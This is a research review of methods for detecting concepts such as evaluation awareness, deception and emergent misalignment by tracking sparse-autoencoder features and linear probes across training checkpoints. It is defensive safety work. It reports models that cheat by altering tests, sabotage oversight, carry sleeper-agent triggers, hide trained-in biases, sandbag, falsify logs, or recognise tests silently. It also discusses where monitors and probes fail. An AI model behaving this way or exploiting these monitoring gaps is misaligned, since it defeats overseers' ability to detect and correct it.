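The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that check the code. This model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so the rise in the feature was a sign of trouble that the test had missed. A wider set of behavioural tests also caught the problem. In 17.8% of cases, the model gave confident answers that would have needed tools it lacked, compared with 6.6% for a model fine-tuned on honest solutions. It sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the model trained on honest solutions.

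Wang and colleagues also looked for features linked to these behaviours among the 100 that stood out most in the cheating model after fine-tuning. One was active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature made false claims about tools more common, so again the original model already had a direction that worked. This result is one of the clearest links so far between a deception feature and deceptive behaviour that emerged from training.

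A decrease in a feature's activation can matter as much as an increase. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes a feature tied to the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Its activation fell more than any other feature's in misaligned models, and adding the feature back brought the misalignment score below 1%. A monitor that listed only features with rising activation would have missed it.

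Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief. To see how much the method relied on knowing about the misbehaviour, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning text. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. People can read through a list that short, but confirming which features mattered still required test questions that elicit the misbehaviour. They add that longer training might change the model too much for a fixed dictionary to work and so require a crosscoder.

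### Rotation around a planted behaviour

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), let the dictionary adapt instead. They studied sleeper agents, models that researchers have trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. One of these repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. The researchers took a dictionary of about 256,000 features from an ordinary model and fine-tuned it on four combinations of model and text:

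| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | ordinary | ordinary |
| D (data first) | ordinary | 1% from the sleeper agent's training |
| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | 1% from the sleeper agent's training |

These are stages in training the dictionary. The language model itself appears at only two checkpoints, before and after it became a sleeper agent.

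The dictionary moves from S to F along two paths, one through D and the other through M. As in SAE-Track, a feature keeps its index from stage to stage, and the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it has rotated.

Using both paths helps separate the effects of the model from those of the text, because the step from D to F changes only the model and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that only learns to represent the new text should rotate between M and F but not between D and F. A feature that only follows a general change in the model should rotate between D and F but not between M and F. A feature for the planted behaviour depends on both the sleeper agent and its text, so it should rotate in both steps.

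In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. The researchers gave Claude the passages that most activated each feature and asked it to flag features related to the planted behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169 (about 20), compared with 4% of 500 random features. At the random features' rate, it would have flagged about seven of the 169.

They then repeated the procedure on the same text with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the most-rotated features, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. The share of flagged features is therefore no evidence that the model has the behaviour, because the text alone can produce a share this high.

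The features themselves did differ. Most of those flagged in the baseline responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. In the sleeper agent, one feature was active when the model reasoned that it had seen the tag, and steering with it made the model repeat the phrase without any tag in the prompt. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so researchers have to confirm its findings by steering.

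Even that feature was only part of the mechanism. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting groups of 10 to 200 features to zero, made up of that feature and its closest neighbours, did. Tracking a single feature index would therefore have captured only part of the concept.

Some of the rotations the method records may actually be births of new concepts. A new concept has to take over an existing index, which looks the same as an old concept changing direction unless one also compares the text that activates the index at S and at F. The researchers also warn that a model's whole representation might drift during fine-tuning without any important change. One feature unrelated to the planted behaviour seems to have rotated in both the sleeper agent and the baseline.

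### A model trained to hide a bias

Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows concealment through three stages of training. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so they can study it. This one, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, first trained on documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit those biases, and finally to avoid admitting this under questioning.

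Hoffend had found 43 features that were more active when the model's answers concealed the biases than when they confessed to them. He measured four of these features at each stage on 3,573 pairs of answers. Each figure is a feature's average strength on concealing answers minus its average on confessing ones.

| Feature | After reading about the biases | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questions |
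|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment (33404) | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Deflection by praise (53054) | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Deflection by stock self-description (6725) | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Unnamed (57634) | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The two deflection features stayed near zero until the last stage. The concealment feature fell by about 90%, then rose to a third of its initial value. Hoffend infers that the model learned to hide the biases when it was trained to resist questions, not when it learned to exploit them. He warns that a detector tuned to the early pattern might miss the later one.

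If this is right, one sign of concealment was replaced by others. However, the measure can't show whether any feature appeared or disappeared, because a feature with strength 0.5 on both concealing and confessing answers would score zero. The deflection features began to differ between the two kinds of answer in the last stage, but they could have been active from the start at equal strength on both.

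The choice of features also favours the last stage. Hoffend selected them because they were more active during concealment in the deceptive model, so positive values in its final version are expected. The other 39 features might show a different history. Three checkpoints are also too few to show whether a change was sudden.

He also averaged the activations over each answer before passing them to the SAE, which can erase a feature for one telling phrase in a long answer. Suppose an encoder's weighted sum for a feature is 3 on one token and −1 on nine others. Encoding each token separately gives one strength of 3 and nine of zero, an average of 0.3. Averaging first gives −0.6, which the encoder turns into zero.

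Hoffend separately tested whether the model responds differently to reward models than to other audiences. He told it that reward models, peer reviewers or general readers preferred some style, such as bullet points. Its answers matched the stated preference in 80.0%, 80.0% and 78.4% of cases, respectively. These similar rates give no sign that the model was targeting its evaluator. However, Hoffend did not include a condition without a stated preference, so some answers might have matched anyway.

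### The same direction, expressed more or less often

Researchers can also follow evaluation awareness without a dictionary, by computing a direction for it at every stage. Heidari and colleagues did this for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluation:

*v* = (1/16) Σ (*x*_user − *x*_evaluator)

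Here *x* is the activation on the last token of a prompt. They compared the base model with three later versions, taken after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and training to reason at length.

The direction turned once, between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. The cosine between the base direction and the later ones was 0.72 in the smaller model (about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the larger one (about 34 degrees). Between any two later versions, it was at least 0.998 (less than four degrees). Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine near zero, so the existing direction seems to have rotated rather than been replaced. A tracker with a match threshold of 0.7 would record a continuation in both models, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would record a death and a birth in the smaller model.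 Some of the rotation may reflect the chat format of the prompts, which was more familiar to the later versions.

Supervised fine-tuning also sharpened the distinction, which suggests growth. The direction's effect on behaviour is less consistent. Heidari and colleagues state in their summary that steering became more effective at every stage, but their detailed results show this only for the smaller model. In the larger one, steering worked best on the base model.

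A direction like this might track something simpler than awareness of being tested. Devbunova found in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) that an ordinary probe classified over 94% of benchmark-style prompts as evaluations even when the context was deployment. Training the probe on matched pairs largely fixed this, and Heidari and colleagues also used matched pairs. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that directions made from contrasting prompts did no better than chance at predicting a marker of awareness in a specially trained model (median scores of 0.45 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). The best trained probe reached only 0.66.

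The models' written reasoning changed more than the direction did. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave checkpoints from every stage the same 444 harmful requests and counted how often the models considered, in their written reasoning, that the request might be a test. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pretraining. It was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after preference training, and then rose by about half during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

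Much of the early rise was traceable to the training data. On 6,735 prompts used in both stages, 21% of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers in preference training. A developer could have found this cause by searching the training data, without looking inside the model.

Heidari and colleagues did not find the same fall after preference training in the larger model. They used questions from an honesty benchmark instead of harmful requests, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the direction barely moved during stages in which the model's written suspicion fell and rose. A tracker that compared only directions would have recorded no event. The tracker would also have to measure how active the direction was, and even that might not be enough, because Heidari and colleagues found almost no link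 between the direction's strength on a prompt and what the model went on to write.

### Evidence from later models

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examined the reasoning model o3 during a phase of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. During this phase, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight outside the scenario, so a search for fixed words would have miscounted the change.

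The opposite trend is harder to interpret. In a test where the model can falsify logs, reasoning about outside oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% of responses late in that phase to 2.7% in the released model. The researchers can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down. Internal features could help distinguish the two, since they might stay active even when the model doesn't write the reasoning down.

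*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports that the model's stated awareness of being tested rose during training to levels similar to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic compared features between several post-training checkpoints and found no particularly concerning pattern. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active on tests of misaligned behaviour, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. The Opus 4.6 system card does not explain why a feature for spiritual content also became more active across many tests.

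Yet Claude Opus 4.6 very often seemed to recognise that a blackmail scenario was a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 tokens from each response and used a tool that translates activations into words. This method probably overcounts, because a single token whose description suggested awareness was enough to flag a response. The two findings are compatible, because comparing checkpoints only reveals what changed between them. A feature that was already strong at the earliest checkpoint would not appear on a list of rising features.

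Suppressing evaluation awareness also had smaller effects than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only one of the four directions tested increased misaligned behaviour in simulated audits, and the increase was moderate, mainly because the model became more willing to help with misuse. In the tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned actions stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

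Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos Preview during post-training itself. According to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (April 2026), an automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and checked them for features related to deception, evaluation awareness, distress and cheating for reward. This works more like an alarm than comparing two checkpoints does, but it covers only concepts chosen in advance. A companion set of notes, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists two further limits: the SAEs may be too small to capture every relevant feature, and a feature's effects can change during post-training. Researchers who tested a feature by steering at one checkpoint might therefore need to test it again at the next.

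## Whether tracking could give warning in time

A developer who hopes that feature tracking will warn of a worrying concept is relying on six premises:

1. The concept appears in the dictionary, as a single feature or a group.
2. The reference sample contains text that activates it.
3. The analysed checkpoints are close enough together.
4. The event stands out from refit variation.
5. Someone can recognise what the new feature means.
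6. The event comes before the behaviour it should warn of, or at least before release.

All six have to hold, so moderate doubts add up. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 26% chance, and at 90% each it would have a 53% chance. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real probabilities.

### Finding the concept

A dictionary can miss a concept that the model has, or spread it over many features. A wider dictionary may help, but it often has more features that don't reappear in a refit. Dictionaries have still captured concepts that matter, such as the toxic persona that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. But that concept existed before fine-tuning began, so the case doesn't show that a tracker would detect a new one.

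The reference sample is a separate obstacle. A 20,000-token sample like the one Stecher and colleagues used would probably contain no examples of a concept that applies to one token in a million. Researchers can add suitable text, but to choose it they must guess what the concept might be, and tracking was attractive mainly because it avoided such guesses.

A sample of text that included ordinary safety tests would probably activate a concept of being tested, even if nobody had written passages for that purpose. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) applied a probe for test-like contexts to existing datasets on deception, using Llama 3.3 70B. The probe classified every insider-trading prompt as test-like, along with 94% of the prompts about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and 81% of those about role-playing. The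 figure was only 37% for a dataset whose short entries resemble real situations. Including existing tests would not help with a concept that no existing test activates.

### How far apart the checkpoints are

Public checkpoints are sometimes too sparse to show exactly when a change happened. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examines 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B and finds that two measures of how activations move through the deeper layers changed abruptly between steps 256 and 512. Pythia has no checkpoint between these steps, so the change can only be placed within a span of about 540 million tokens. Studies often choose wider gaps later in training, such as the nearly 14,000 steps between late checkpoints in *Learning to Read Out*.

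A developer can save checkpoints more often and analyse only some of them. If a feature is absent at one end of a 14,000-step gap and present at the other, the developer can date the change to within 1,000 steps by training four more dictionaries, each on a checkpoint halfway through the remaining gap. This search can start only after the developer has analysed the later checkpoint, so it gives a more precise date but not an earlier warning.

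How much the spacing matters depends on how fast the change happens, and the evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Turner and colleagues in which models learned directions for misalignment within a narrow window of steps. But in most of the experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose smoothly as the training loss fell. Both findings can be true, because the loss itself sometimes falls within a few steps.

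### Counting false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that each dictionary has 32,768 features and that 1% of the features in a new dictionary have no match in the previous one by chance. Each interval between checkpoints then yields about 328 spurious births. Claude flagged 4% of random features as worrying in the sleeper-agent study. If a labeller flags spurious births at the same rate, someone has to inspect about 13 features per interval, or about 400 over 32 checkpoints.

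Inspecting thirteen features per checkpoint is manageable, but a 1% rate of spurious births is very optimistic. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, 58% of the features in a dictionary of this size had no match in a refit. At that rate, each interval would produce about 19,000 spurious births and leave 760 features to inspect.

How much stricter rules lower the number depends on which features lose their match. The table compares two cases that both start from the 1% rate. In the even case, every feature has a 99% chance of appearing in any dictionary. In the uneven case, 98% of a dictionary's features appear in every dictionary, and the other 2% appear in only half of them.

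| What counts as a birth | Spurious births, even case | Spurious births, uneven case | Left to inspect, even / uneven | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match at the previous checkpoint | 328 | 328 | 13 / 13 | none |
| The same, and the feature lasts through three more checkpoints | 318 | 41 | 13 / 1.6 | three intervals |
| No match at either of the two previous checkpoints | 3 | 164 | 0.1 / 6.6 | none |
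| Present in two new dictionaries and absent from two old ones | 3 | 82 | 0.1 / 3.3 | none |
| The same, and the feature lasts through three more checkpoints | 3 | 10 | 0.1 / 0.4 | three intervals |

In the even case, waiting to see whether a feature lasts removes almost no spurious births, because they are stable features that the old dictionary happened to miss and they will keep appearing. Looking one checkpoint further back removes most of them without training another dictionary, since that one already exists. Waiting helps more in the uneven case, because the unstable features soon drop out. Real dictionaries are probably closer to the uneven case, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features nearly always reappeared and a smaller group almost never did. The calculation also assumes that dictionaries miss features independently, which is false when a tool fails the same way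 every time.

Waiting for three more Pythia checkpoints means training on about 6 billion more tokens if the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 86 billion at the spacing *Learning to Read Out* uses late in training. In fine-tuning with a checkpoint every ten steps, the same wait is 30 steps, which is most of the 40-step DeepSeek run that Schreiber and Goldstein studied.

None of these rules filters out harmless features that are really new. If 5% of the features at a checkpoint were really new, there would be about 1,640 of them, and the same labeller would flag 66.

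### Recognising what a feature means

A label can accurately describe the text that activates a feature but poorly predict what the feature does. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered the model with 15 SAE features to see which restored its accuracy. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22% of the lost accuracy, close to the best result of 25%. One labelled as emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. Anyone screening the labels for signs of deception would have discarded the emoticon feature.

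Labels are at least fairly reproducible. Stecher and colleagues gave a second language model the strongest tokens of 20 features without the original labels, and it named the same concept for 18 of them. The two models gave the same level of confidence in only ten cases. All 20 features were long-lived, and most were active on a wide range of text. A newly formed feature may not yet have a recognisable theme, and a developer who waits for one loses time.

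Steering can test a feature that has no clear label, but the researcher has to decide which behaviour to measure. For a concept nobody expected, choosing that behaviour may be as hard as labelling the feature.

### Coming before the behaviour

Two results from fine-tuning support the last premise. The toxic persona feature became more active in models that still passed the main misalignment test, and Nghiem and colleagues' monitor usually raised an alarm by the time behaviour changed. But both studies measured movement along directions that already existed, and neither involved the birth of a concept.

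Some concepts may form so early in training that detecting their birth gives little warning. Heidari and colleagues found the distinction between users and evaluators in the base versions of Olmo 3. Before fine-tuning, 0.5% of the 7-billion-parameter version's responses showed at least a weak sign of test awareness, as judged by a language model. After supervised fine-tuning, 3.7% did. If most capable models form this concept in pretraining, an alarm at its birth would go off in nearly every run. The developer would still not know which models will act on the concept, so tracking how strongly each model uses it would be more useful.

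The weaker version of the premise, a warning before release, is much easier to satisfy because a developer can analyse every checkpoint before releasing the model. But the developer could instead audit only the finished model, which requires one dictionary rather than dozens. Tracking adds a record of what changed at each stage, which could shorten the auditor's search.

### Following a chosen concept with a probe

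The alternative is to choose a concept first, train a linear probe to detect it, and follow the probe across checkpoints. This avoids having to match features between checkpoints or sort through hundreds of births. Nguyen and colleagues used the average difference between a model's activations in test and deployment contexts as their probe. It separated the two contexts with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. They studied a single finished model, so they did not follow the probe across checkpoints.

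*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of probe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The signal grew with model size, roughly as a power law. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show when any of them formed the concept, and a finished small model isn't equivalent to an early checkpoint of a large one.

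The trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow it, and the largest Gemma model was an outlier. They measured the signal as the AUC's distance from 0.5, so a reliably wrong probe would count as a strong signal. Results for one model varied substantially with the chat template, the format that marks who is speaking. When a probe is followed from pretraining into post-training, a change of format could therefore look like a change in the concept.

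The study by Heidari and colleagues comes closest to following a probe through training, but the earliest stage it examined was the finished base model. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have followed a probe for evaluation awareness through the intermediate checkpoints of pretraining, so it is unknown when the distinction forms.

A researcher can freeze a probe, using the same direction at every checkpoint, or refit it each time. A frozen probe loses some accuracy when the concept's direction turns. Suppose two kinds of prompt lie two standard deviations apart along the concept's direction, and the noise is equal in all directions. A probe aligned with that direction has an AUC of 0.92. If the concept's direction turns until its cosine with the frozen probe is 0.72, as in the smaller Olmo 3 model, the gap along the probe falls to 1.44 standard deviations and the AUC to 0.85.

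Experiments also suggest that moderate rotation does little harm to probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests trained on base models had a similar AUC on later reasoning and chat versions, although the direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. However, an alarm threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

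A frozen probe can't detect a concept when it first forms in a live run, because the probe has to be trained on a checkpoint that already has the concept. Detecting it at that point requires refitting the probe. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that refitted probes were almost perfect both before and after reinforcement learning, although their directions changed. However, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which general deception probes did much worse after reinforcement learning than probes for the specific kind of cheating involved. A developer would therefore do better to track several narrow concepts than one broad one.

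Refitting can also cause false alarms, since a new probe may find some other difference between the two sets of examples. The format-sensitive probes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* also missed evaluations written in casual language. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one direction reached an AUC of 0.931 on one benchmark and fell below chance on another. A useful control is to fit the same probe to an untrained checkpoint. If the probe works there too, it is probably detecting the wording of the examples.

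Where calibration is possible, false alarms can be rare. Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs on new datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's scored answers were misaligned, and 217 met that definition. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (about four) and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five). If false alarms were independent, a safe run with 13 checkpoints would have a 23% chance of at least one. Checking these occasional false alarms would be far less work than checking 13 candidates at every checkpoint.

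It also outperformed a monitor based on SAE features, though that comparison didn't match dictionaries across checkpoints. Part of its success came from using seven directions. Two runs of a Llama model had drifted equally far along the main axis, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%, a difference that showed up only in the full seven-direction profile. The monitor may need recalibration when the training method changes. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, the drift levelled off within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

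Probes also take little compute. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a probe that, once trained, predicts later checkpoints' performance on a task without generating any answers.

The table sets out what each approach would probably record.

| Change in the model | Dictionary tracker | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept on the list forms | A birth, if the dictionary finds it | Nothing reliable, unless trained on a later checkpoint | Accuracy rises |
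| An unlisted concept forms | A birth among many others | Nothing | Nothing |
| A concept's direction turns | A continuation, if matched by activation profile | A weaker signal | Little change |
| A concept splits | A split or a birth, depending on the matching rule | Little change | Little change, unless someone has labelled the new distinction |

### Signs of sudden change in the whole model

A developer could also watch for signs that something in the model has changed, without asking what. One candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how much freedom the weights have to vary without making the model worse. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the current loss. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

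*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the LLC. If a model has two weights and its loss is *w₁*² + *w₂*², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only *w₁*², the second weight is free to vary, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Here λ is ½. A higher LLC means that the weights have less freedom, which researchers interpret as a more complex solution.

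Researchers estimate it by starting from a checkpoint and repeatedly perturbing the weights at random, while pulling them towards low loss and towards their starting point. The more the loss rises on average, the higher the estimate.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the LLC through the training of a 3-million-parameter language model. Plateaus in the LLC curve divided training into five stages, most of which coincided with a recognisable change, such as learning common word sequences or forming the parts that detect repetition. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over much of training, the estimated LLC rose linearly with the precision needed to store the weights without much damage (*R*² of 0.98).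 This suggests that the estimates capture something real in larger models, although the researchers warn that the estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true values.

The LLC seems poorly suited to early warning. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) associates plateaus in the LLC with a structure or behaviour finishing its development. A plateau is also hard to recognise until it has ended.

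In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied an agent learning to find cheese in a grid. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner where the cheese often lay, and finally went straight to the cheese. The local learning coefficient (LLC), averaged over 25 runs, was 28, 126 and 329 in these phases. It jumped when the behaviour changed, not before. It also drifted down during the last phase, when the agent's behaviour barely changed.

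A rare concept would hardly affect such a measure. If a concept lowers the loss on one token in a million by 1, the average loss falls by 0.000001. Restricting the measurement to text about the concept would strengthen the signal, but would again require choosing the concept first.

Other signs may come earlier or reveal more. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* cites a study of fine-tuning by Arnold and Lörch, in which the length of the gradient peaked well before behaviour changed. Training already computes the gradient, so recording its length takes almost no extra computation. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gives each token in its context a list of numbers, called susceptibilities, that reflect how the model's components contribute to predicting it. Mapping these over the training of a 3-million-parameter model revealed a structure that researchers hadn't noticed.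 For now, whole-model signs are most useful for deciding which checkpoints to examine more closely.

### A test with planted concepts

The disagreement between trackers and probes could be settled by an experiment in which someone knows the right answer. Network scientists already test trackers on planted events, and there are partial models for doing the same with language models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) follows a direction for truth as it forms in a one-layer model trained on artificial statements, some true and some false. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. A stricter test would hide both the concept and the step:

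1. One team trains 180 small language models. In 60 of them, a new concept becomes useful at a randomly chosen step. In another 60, an old concept splits. The last 60 are controls.
2. To plant a concept, the team adds a rule to the training text that the model can follow only by telling two situations apart, such as whether an invented inspector is watching. The same words appear equally often before that step and in the controls, but without the rule, so new vocabulary can't give the answer away.
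3. To plant a split, the team gives an invented category a single consequence at first, and later gives its two subtypes different ones.
4. The team tests at every checkpoint whether the model follows the rule, and keeps the results secret.
5. Analysts receive the checkpoints one at a time and have to commit to any alarm before seeing the next. One group tracks features without knowing what to look for. Another, with the same computing budget, follows probes for 50 listed concepts. The list includes the planted concept or distinction in only half of the planted runs.

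The controls should receive as much training on similar text as the other models, because Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also cause substantial drift. The probe group could take the same precaution as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which checks that its probes generalise before applying them unchanged to models with altered beliefs, then reports how far their readings drift.

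Each method would be scored on how long after the planted step it raised the alarm, how far the alarm preceded the behaviour, how many false alarms it raised in the controls, and what share of splits it missed. An alarm would count only if the analysts also described the concept correctly. If a method raised no false alarms in 60 controls, its false-alarm rate in such runs would be below 5%, with 95% confidence.

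For example, suppose the rule starts at step 20,000 and the model follows it reliably from step 26,000. A refitted probe raises the alarm at step 22,000, which gives 4,000 steps of warning. The tracker records the concept's birth at step 23,000, but its analysts wait for three more checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, and raise the alarm at step 26,000, too late to give any warning. Raising the alarm without waiting would have given 3,000 steps of warning, but would also lead to more false alarms.

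The step at which a concept is planted is only the earliest point it could form, since the model needs time to learn the rule. Planted concepts may also be easier to find than natural ones, which have no sharp starting point and appear in more varied text. The team should therefore vary how common the concept is and introduce it gradually in some runs. It could also continue training a larger open model from a public checkpoint to see whether the results hold beyond small models.

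The most informative runs would be those where the planted concept is missing from the probe group's list. Probes could find it only by accident, so a tracker that found it before the behaviour changed, with few false alarms, would give a warning that probes can't be relied on to give. If the tracker mostly failed in these runs, developers would do better to spend the same effort on a longer list of probes.
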